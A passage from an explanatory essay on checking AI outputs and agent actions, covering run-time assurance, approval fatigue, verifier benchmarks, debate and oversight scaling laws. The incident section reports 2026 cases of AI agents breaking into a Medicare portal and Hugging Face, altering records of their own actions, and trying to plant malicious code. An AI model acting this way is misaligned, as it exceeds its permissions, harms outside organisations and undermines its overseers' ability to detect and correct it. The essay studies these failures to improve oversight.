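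Every judgement about research directions has the same gap, because rejected ideas usually go untested. If a funder supports 10 out of 100 proposals and eight succeed, it still can't tell whether it chose well, since the other 90 might have succeeded just as often. Si and colleagues partly avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random, so participants also worked on ideas they might never have chosen. A funder could similarly fund a random sample of the rejected proposals and, after some years, learn whether its experts choose better than chance.

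This trial would need to be large, like one that looks for rare harms, because important results are also rare. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a direction where 10% of projects lead to a major advance from one where 5% do, researchers would need about 430 projects in each direction. That is about twenty times as many projects in total as Si and colleagues managed. Kirgis and colleagues, whose graders needed deep knowledge of the question, could study only two.

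Whether a research direction seems successful can also depend on when people judge it. In 2000, many AI researchers would have called neural networks a modest success at best, but by 2020 they dominated the field. As with medical advice, the AI system that recommended a direction will probably be obsolete by the time anyone can judge the result.

Even a very large, long trial could compare only research directions that somebody had proposed. If reviewers and AI systems all overlook the same promising question, nobody works on it, and the missed opportunity does not appear in the trial's results.

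## Incident reports and guards for actions in the world

A poor research proposal does little damage until somebody carries it out, but AI agents can now carry out their own plans. They edit files, send messages, buy things and run commands on other people's computers.

An action is harder to check than a text because its effects depend on the state of the world. Deleting a folder is fine if a backup exists, but the command looks the same if last night's backup failed. Effects can also take time to appear, as when an agent changes a hospital's ordering rules and a medicine runs out three months later. Some effects can't be undone, such as a stranger reading a patient's records.

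Actions also have side effects that no specification lists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a hypothetical robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its instructions don't mention the vase. Adding a rule about vases would not prevent other kinds of damage. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more general rule, which penalises an agent for making situations unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing. Breaking the vase incurs a penalty because no later action can restore it. They tested the rule in tiny simulated worlds where a program could list every possible situation, which is impossible for a real kitchen.

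A series of permitted actions can also do harm. An agent that is allowed to read customers' files and email suppliers can leak a file by reading it and then emailing it to a supplier. A guard that checks each action separately would allow both. Checking every possible series in advance is infeasible, since an agent with 20 permitted actions can combine them into about 10 trillion series of ten.

A program can check a lot before an action takes effect. Suppose an agent is about to delete the accounts of customers who have not logged in since 2020. A guard can run the same search without deleting anything and count the results. If the company expects about 200 accounts and the search finds 48,000, the guard stops the deletion. This takes a second or so and catches a common type of mistake, but it won't reveal that one of the customers is suing the company, which must therefore keep that customer's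 records.

The world may also change between the check and the action. If an account holds $500 and a guard allows a $400 payment, another agent may spend $300 before the payment goes through. Banks can prevent this by briefly locking the account, but no similar lock can keep a busy street from changing.

### Stopping distance and run-time assurance

Physical movement is often easier to guard than office work. Consider a driverless vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (m/s). Its brakes reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second, and it takes half a second to react. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking rate, the distance it needs to stop is

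$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 15 \text{ metres}.$$

The guard blocks a speed of 10 m/s when the nearest obstacle ahead is less than 15 metres away. At 10 metres, it allows up to about 7.8 m/s. It works the same way whether a neural network or a random number generator produced the speed.

The calculation is reliable only if its numbers are accurate. If rain halves the braking rate, the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, and a guard that still assumed 15 would let it hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The vehicle also needs more room if the obstacle is moving towards it. A cyclist approaching at 5 m/s covers another 12.5 metres in the 2.5 seconds the vehicle takes to stop on a dry road. The guard can't react to anything the sensors miss, and it tests only for collisions, so it wouldn't stop an ambulance from driving safely to the wrong hospital.

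Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. A monitor watches a complicated controller while it operates and hands over to a simpler one before the situation becomes unrecoverable. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It works in four steps:

1. The complicated controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out where that action could leave the system by the time of the next check.
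3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The vehicle's simple controller only brakes. At 10 m/s, if the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the vehicle moves one metre between checks. With 16 metres of room it may continue, because at the next check it will still have the 15 metres it needs to stop. With 15.5 metres it could still stop in time, but it has to brake now because it would have only 14.5 metres at the next check.

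Only the monitor and the simple controller need to be trustworthy. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with a similar guard in 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. If waiting longer would bring the path too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness. Its designers gave doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way higher priority than avoiding collisions. False rejections can lead to deaths here too,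 because a pilot who finds the system annoying can switch it off.

These guards work because the physics is well known, a few variables such as speed and height describe the danger, and there is a safe state to return to. Even a normally safe fallback can fail if the system classifies its situation wrongly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

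### Guaranteed safe AI

The guaranteed safe AI proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, extends this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. Its three parts are a world model, a specification and a verifier. For the vehicle, the world model would include the braking equation and the accuracy of the sensors, and the specification might be that the vehicle never hits an obstacle. The verifier would check a proof that, if the world model is right, the vehicle meets the specification.

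The guarantee can be a limit on a probability. An AI system that manages a power grid might come with a proof that the chance of a major blackout in any year is below one in a million. A proof assistant could check this proof as reliably as a proof about software, but somebody would still have to justify the model of the grid, including how it represents weather, equipment and customers.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), considers the world model the weak part of formal verification. Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the description it starts from. He doubts that anyone can model the most worrying threats accurately enough, because they involve living things and human societies. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions, which may be impossible to collect. He also doubts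 that AI will help enough with this before it becomes dangerous.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the model. If the proof limits the chance of harm to $\varepsilon$ when the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters is $\delta$, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, the overall assurance is about 1%, and a stronger proof would barely improve it. Unlike $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ usually comes from somebody's judgement.

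Nora Ammann, who helped write the proposal, replied to its critics in 2025. She argued that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a model, which doesn't have to describe everything and can be deliberately cautious. In the vehicle example, nobody needs to know exactly how slippery the road is. If the guard is designed on the assumption that the brakes can always decelerate the vehicle by at least 1 m/s², as on ice, it requires 55 metres at 10 m/s and is safe on any better surface. Uncertainty about the road then causes false rejections, so the vehicle will often have to drive more slowly than is necessary for safety.

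Supporters also argue that engineers can choose systems that are easy to model. An AI system that may only set the temperature of a sealed tank has fewer ways to affect the world than one with a web browser. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, then switch to a trusted fallback if the two differ, as in Simplex. This helps if errors in the model become visible before they cause harm.

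These replies are convincing for grids, vehicles and factories, where engineers already know reliable limits. They are weaker for harms that depend on how people react. Nobody knows the largest effect a false rumour could have on an election, and a model that allowed for any effect would make the guard block every message. Dickson's objection therefore rules out the proposal for many of the jobs people want to give AI agents, but not for all of them.

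### Spending limits, undo and approval

For those jobs, companies mostly use simpler guards that limit the damage without predicting it. If an agent can spend at most $200 a day, it cannot lose more than that in a day. The limit has to apply to the total, because a $50 limit on each purchase would still allow a thousand purchases. It also has to apply to all the agents together, because a company with 1,000 agents and a $200 limit for each could lose $200,000 in a day. A spending limit doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as an agent ordering an $8 lunch that could endanger someone with a nut allergy.

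A second approach is to make actions reversible. A database can treat a group of changes as a single transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and a file system can keep deleted files for 30 days. These guards let people undo a mistake if they notice it before the action becomes final. They can't undo the harm of somebody outside having seen the data.

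The third approach is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since most requests were probably harmless. If 1% of requests were harmful, users who refused 7% of all requests could have caught every harmful one or none.

Older research on warnings gives more direct reasons for doubt. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of computer systems that warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many of those overrides were justified, but frequent unnecessary warnings teach people to ignore warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections,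 compared with 33% for Firefox users. The users may have differed, and Firefox remembered earlier exceptions, but the gap suggests that a warning's design greatly affects whether people heed it.

People also miss rare problems even when looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position, because nearly every request is fine. The request may also leave out what matters most. It might show the command the agent wants to run, but not that last night's backup failed.

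Asking people for permission less often should help, because they could give more attention to the remaining requests, especially those for actions that can't be undone. In 2025, Anthropic reported that restricting Claude Code to approved folders and websites cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. But a company has to know which actions can't be undone, and it may not realise that an apparently harmless web search can turn into an intrusion.

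### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That month, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing also acted against real people and organisations. How long each case went unnoticed matters because people can reverse an action only if they know about it.

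| Incident | When it happened | When the agents' operator knew | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, reviewing old records |
| Hugging Face | Main attack 8–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| AISI tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security team |

The Medicare dates come from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That was 54 days after the access. On 10 September the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare, and the agency's staff saw it the next afternoon. By then, any system that kept files for only 30 days would have deleted those from the time of the access.

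The agency had not itself detected the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. People can agree on what happened in an incident and still disagree about how serious it was. In internal messages, the agency rated the impact as low, while Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

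Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorting through security data had helped to flag the intrusion. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July, found evidence of its agents' responsibility on 20 July, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

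Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's staff had already noticed agents misusing an internal system in May and blocked what they were doing. The misuse continued in other ways and contributed to an outage in early July, but the people who dealt with the outage didn't know what the agents had been using the system for. People can therefore notice part of a problem without understanding it well enough to stop it. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found that agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions. A monitor that relies on records the agent can change does not meet the selection condition.

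AISI noticed its incident soonest. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time, and its instructions did not specifically prohibit this kind of behaviour. Anyone designing a guard would have had to anticipate which actions to forbid.

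One check worked in time. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it before it could reach the project's users. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but warned that, in several cases, little except people's vigilance had prevented it.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. In its 1 October update, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says that it has tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and that most of its evaluation work can resume. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued for guards that act sooner, saying that detecting incidents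 afterwards would not be enough.

### What incident reports leave out

These reports prove that agents can cause this kind of harm and that particular safeguards failed to prevent it. They can't show how often agents cause harm, because almost none gives the number of runs that passed without incident. Three break-ins in a thousand runs would be a far higher rate than three in a billion.

Unusually, AISI's report gives the number of runs. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These are not error rates for ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and some runs wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents found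 and used material that an earlier one had left online. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Another problem with public incident databases is that they depend on what journalists write. In August 2026, the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a single entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), that covers incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting entries therefore would not give the number of incidents. An incident that no newspaper reports may have no entry.

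Incident counts omit harm that nobody notices, which also makes detection look faster than it is. The three delays in the table range from a few days to nearly eight weeks, but an intrusion from the same summer that takes five years to discover cannot be in the table yet. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. More thorough searches find more incidents, so a rise in reports after a search like that doesn't necessarily mean that agents are behaving worse.

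Researchers could estimate the number of unnoticed incidents by comparing two independent searches, a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents in its records, the affected organisations separately find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The company found half of the incidents on the organisations' list, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which would total about 80. The two lists contain 50 different incidents, leaving about 30 that nobody noticed. The true number is probably higher, because obvious incidents tend to end up on both lists.

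Companies can also test their monitoring by staging harmful actions in a safe copy of their systems and measuring how many their staff catch and how quickly. The results would cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to stage. Leike proposed a similar test for reviewers, using planted flaws.

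## Experiments on checking as models become more capable

People cannot read 50 petabytes of agents' records, so other AI systems will do much of the checking of AI systems. Whether this works depends on how checking ability changes as models improve. One view is that better models are also better checkers, so AI can check AI however capable it becomes. The opposing view is that generators and checkers tend to miss the same errors, and that a strong generator's remaining mistakes are the ones a checker is least likely to catch. Researchers can test parts of both views by measuring the generation-verification gap on tasks with known answers.

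Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly on its first attempt. It then writes eight answers to each question and picks the one it rates highest, and its pick is right 75% of the time. At least one of the eight answers is right for 90% of the questions, so a perfect checker would reach 90%. The model's own checking therefore achieves half of the possible improvement, 15 of 30 percentage points.

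Researchers disagree about which of these numbers to call the gap. *Mind the Gap* uses the term for the gain from checking. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the gain that imperfect checking misses. Both come to 15 points in the example. If the model picked better and reached 85%, the gap would grow to 25 points under the first definition and shrink to 5 under the second. The rest of this section uses "gap" for the gain from checking.

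### Early measurements

*Mind the Gap* tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and scored them. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with the accuracy of all 128. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems.

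Larger models did gain. The clearest trend was in the relative gap, which divides the gain by the distance to a perfect score. In the example above, that is 15 points out of 40, or 37.5%. When models reasoned before giving a score out of ten, the relative gap rose by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. The gap in points showed no such trend. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point, however well it checks.

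The researchers also had models check each other's answers. For a given generator, the gap grew with a larger checker, but for a given checker it shrank with a larger generator, whose errors were harder to detect. This fits both views, since more capable models were also better at checking.

More surprisingly, only models of about 70 billion parameters gained much on small four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model went from about 9% correct to 26%, while the smaller ones stayed near zero. A Sudoku grid is easy to check only if the checker can apply the rules reliably, and the smaller models apparently could not.

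The gap also almost disappeared within two or three rounds when the researchers trained models on the answers that passed the models' own checks. This happened at every model size they tried. The models' answers became less varied too, perhaps because the checks rejected rare correct answers.

### Facts that models recognise but cannot produce

On trivia questions, *Mind the Gap* found almost no gap at any model size. Its explanation was that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so checking adds little information. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers themselves, but this difference mostly disappeared with more training. During later training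 on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers sooner than the ability to recognise them.

Leading models show the same pattern for facts that received moderate coverage. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When someone else proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. The two studies' results may differ because the models in *Mind the Gap* had to check their own answers. A model that has just produced a wrong score probably tends somewhat to accept it, whereas a wrong score from someone else is more likely to look unfamiliar.

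When Davidson and colleagues retrained models to change a fact, the models produced the new answer but often accepted the old one as well. Leading models showed a similar weakness with the weekly American singles chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A checker with this weakness would accept outdated facts.

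Checking one model's answers with a model from another company helps less than might be expected. On share prices, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 were each more than 90% accurate, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. Requiring both models to agree would therefore let through more than twice as many mistakes as it would if their errors were independent. Looking up a share price is a better check than asking either model.

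### Proofs from mathematics competitions

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on harder work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which asked for a proof and not just a final answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions and found 42% of them wrong. A step also counted as wrong if it lacked enough justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

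The researchers then had 29 AI checkers grade the same steps. They averaged each checker's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on wrong ones, so a checker that passed everything would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, while GPT-4.1, from earlier the same year, scored 56.2%. The weaker checkers did badly because they passed nearly every step. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

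Giving a checker more time to reason improved its grading considerably. Running a checker quickly up to 16 times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped, since a quick check that misses an unproved claim will probably miss it again. Iyengar found much the same with repeated calls to a judge on mathematics.

Pandit and colleagues also compared how well the three generators wrote steps with how well they graded them. On most problems, a model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which the researchers consider a reason for optimism. But this is a low bar. A model that marked all its own steps as correct would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the steps it got right, so the two shares would be equal. The grading share is higher whenever the model catches more errors than it marks correct steps as wrong.

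The results also partly support the opposing view. All three checkers most easily caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most difficulty with Gemini's mistakes, so Gemini was worse at catching its own mistakes than those of the other models. A company that used Gemini for everything would rely on it to catch those mistakes.

### Whether a checker must be able to solve the problem

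In *Hard2Verify*, the models that were better at checking solutions were mostly also better at solving math problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that some ability to solve a problem may be necessary for checking solutions to it. Checking would then take a lot of resources, since every advance in generators would require an equally advanced checker.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show that a language model can learn to recognise correct answers without being able to produce them. They trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, using pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, but when the researchers asked it to write its own routes, none were valid.

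They also proved that this can happen in general for checkers that score an answer by how much more likely training has made the model to write it. Suppose the untrained model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a valid route, and training makes valid routes ten times likelier without making invalid ones likelier. The tenfold increase is a clear signal that a route is valid, but the model would still write a valid one only about once in 100 million attempts.

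This removes one obstacle to checking strong generators with weaker models. However, training the checker requires labeled pairs. A short program can label them for Hamiltonian cycles, and could serve as the checker itself, but no such program exists for essays or business plans. Razin and colleagues also found that checkers of this type often rely on superficial wording and tend to do worse than a closely related type when answers are paraphrased or translated. A generator searching for outputs that pass could exploit that weakness.

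### Combining weak checkers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver to try to combine many poor checkers into one good one. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver then used up to 33 checkers to choose among the answers.

| Way of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
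| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about 82% of the possible gain. Used as a wrapper, it would still return a wrong answer to about one question in eight, but the improvement is large given how unreliable the individual checkers were. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to imitate Weaver's verdicts. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance while using a small fraction of the computing power.

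Weaver gives more weight to checkers it estimates to be more accurate. It estimates accuracy from how often the checkers agree, so it needs very few known answers. Suppose there are three checkers, each pair gives the same verdict on 82% of outputs, and their errors are independent. If they do better than chance, each must be right about 90% of the time, because two such checkers would both be right on 81% of outputs and both wrong on 1%.

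This calculation fails if the checkers share mistakes, since they could agree just as often while being much less accurate. Weaver's basic method assumes that they do not, but the researchers found that adding more checkers helped less and less because their biases overlapped on hard questions. The researchers could see how much this mattered because they had the correct answers, and Weaver still worked well on these four sets of questions.

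### Critics and debates

An alternative to replacing a weak judge is to give it an AI critic, which points out possible faults in an output. The judge, a person or another model, then confirms or dismisses them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. In one of these experiments, from 2022, larger models were better critics but also wrote outputs that were harder to criticise. *Mind the Gap* likewise measured whether the checker keeps pace with the generator.

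Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with one in which only the proposer argued.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
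| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected good solutions about as often as before. The small changes in the other two pairings could be due to chance.

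Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can and the judge checks what it says. For example, if a critic names an input on which a program fails, a good judge would work through that input. In the critic-judge pairings that did not improve, the judges mostly treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself and checked much less than they did without a critic. This explanation rests on only five pairings, and the three that improved were also the most capable, so general ability might account for the difference.

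Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference, so one round of criticism was enough. Using critics therefore takes fairly few resources. But these results provide little evidence about the debate theorems, whose guarantees depend on a longer exchange in which one side can pursue the other's errors.

### Human and AI judges of debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people longer debates about scientific and technical developments that few members of the public know well. One topic was mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which could be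 the false one.

| Judge | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people. Their starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Still, 57.6% is only 7.6 percentage points better than a coin toss, which is far too low for a wrapper. The five human experiments had 507 participants, about a hundred each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

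Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse (though this could be chance), and most of the other settings showed no comparable benefit. Using larger panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right belief abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong one. The opposite happened when the judges were more varied, which suggests that shared blind spots were part of the problem.

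Weak judges may find a debate between two experts hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. But if both advisers make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve, and the judge may never hear that the point was in doubt.

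In earlier experiments, debate helped much more when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge than when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit therefore came from supplying missing evidence rather than from helping the judge reason. This is still useful for outputs whose merit depends on facts the judge lacks, if the debaters have those facts and the judge can tell real quotations from invented ones.

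Most of these experiments used models not trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another 2026 study found that training with debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. So debate may be better than ordinary training but still not safe against a debater that looks for the judge's weaknesses.

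### Overseeing a much stronger system

In most of these experiments, the judge was only somewhat weaker than the system it judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the difference grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
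- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing both sides.
- In Backdoor Code, a checker looks for a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping a company.

They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. For each game, they fitted lines showing how skill as a guard and as an opponent rose with general ability. They used these lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the guard.

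| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge could be right half the time by guessing. All the estimates fall further as the difference grows.

These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate steps. A trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, and so on up to the strong system. Smaller steps make each task easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the chain works about 59% of the time. Leike has proposed a similar process for training AI assistants, and because one failed step can break the chain, it matters to know when each assistant can be trusted.

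The fitted lines are more encouraging when guards and opponents improve together. In every game except Backdoor Code, guards gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, and they were no better at hiding the faults that did. The main danger in these results is therefore a guard much less capable than the system it oversees, which could happen if a company kept an old, trusted model as the guard while its newest systems improved.

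These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, which researchers instructed to act as opponents. The calculation also extends straight lines beyond the tested range and treats the steps in a chain as independent. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for any real system, but repeating the method with realistic tasks and current models could give better ones.

### What a smaller gap means for a wrapper

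A generator and checker together may still be reliable when the benefit of checking shrinks. Suppose 60% of a generator's outputs are good, and a checker accepts 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. About 12% of the accepted outputs are then bad. Now suppose a better generator produces 95% good outputs, but its remaining mistakes are so subtle that the checker accepts 40% of them. Checking now raises the share of good outputs by only 3 percentage points, down from 28, but only about 2% of the accepted outputs are bad.

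That improvement depends on people giving the generator the same tasks as before, and they are more likely to give a better generator harder ones. If only 60% of its outputs on the harder tasks are good, and the checker still accepts 40% of the bad ones, about 22% of the accepted outputs are bad, nearly twice as many as before. The view that AI can check AI is therefore most convincing when the set of tasks is fixed, while blind spots are most worrying on tasks at the limit of what generators can do.

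Nobody knows which of these cases describes uncheckable outputs, because these measurements, like the error rates for advice, needed a known answer or a clear winner. Researchers can imitate an open question by hiding the answer from the judge, but only if somebody has already settled the question. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their findings extend to work that no program can check, but they have not tested this.

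Weaver's method of estimating accuracy from agreement can be unreliable as a substitute for an answer key, because checkers may agree when they share a bias. If three AI checkers agree about research proposals 82% of the time, each may be right about 90% of the time, or all three may have learned from the same published papers to prefer fashionable ideas.

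## Economic estimates of the uncheckable share

Tests on a fixed set of questions cannot show whether the uncheckable share is growing, because people give better AI systems harder tasks. The answer depends on the mix of everything AI produces, and on whether one counts the outputs or adds up their value.

In a hypothetical market, AI first produces 60 checkable outputs, such as bookkeeping entries, and 40 uncheckable ones, such as business strategies. Each sells for $1. Some years later, it produces 600 checkable outputs that sell for 5 cents each and 60 uncheckable ones that still sell for $1 each.

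| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable outputs | 60 at $1 | 600 at $0.05 |
| Uncheckable outputs | 40 at $1 | 60 at $1 |
| Uncheckable share by number | 40% | 9% |
| Uncheckable share by value | 40% | 67% |

People now buy ten times as many checkable outputs at a twentieth of the price, so their spending on them falls from $60 to $30. This result depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If people had bought 1,800 checkable outputs at 5 cents, they would have spent $90, and the uncheckable share by value would have stayed at 40%.

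Prices are also an imperfect measure of value. A bookkeeping entry that used to cost a shopkeeper $1 is just as useful at 5 cents, while a strategy that sells for $1 may be worthless. The 67% is a share of spending, which may differ from the share of benefit.

Three forces are at work:

1. AI takes on tasks that were once out of its reach. This raises the uncheckable share if the new tasks are harder to check than the old ones.
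2. New tools make some outputs checkable. AI can translate a written proof into Lean, a simulation can replace some physical tests, and better instruments can detect an effect sooner. This lowers the share by number and by value.
3. Checkable outputs become cheap, because developers can easily train AI to produce them and buyers can safely switch to the cheapest supplier. This lowers the share by number if people buy more of them, but raises it by value if total spending on them falls.

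### Two costs and four zones

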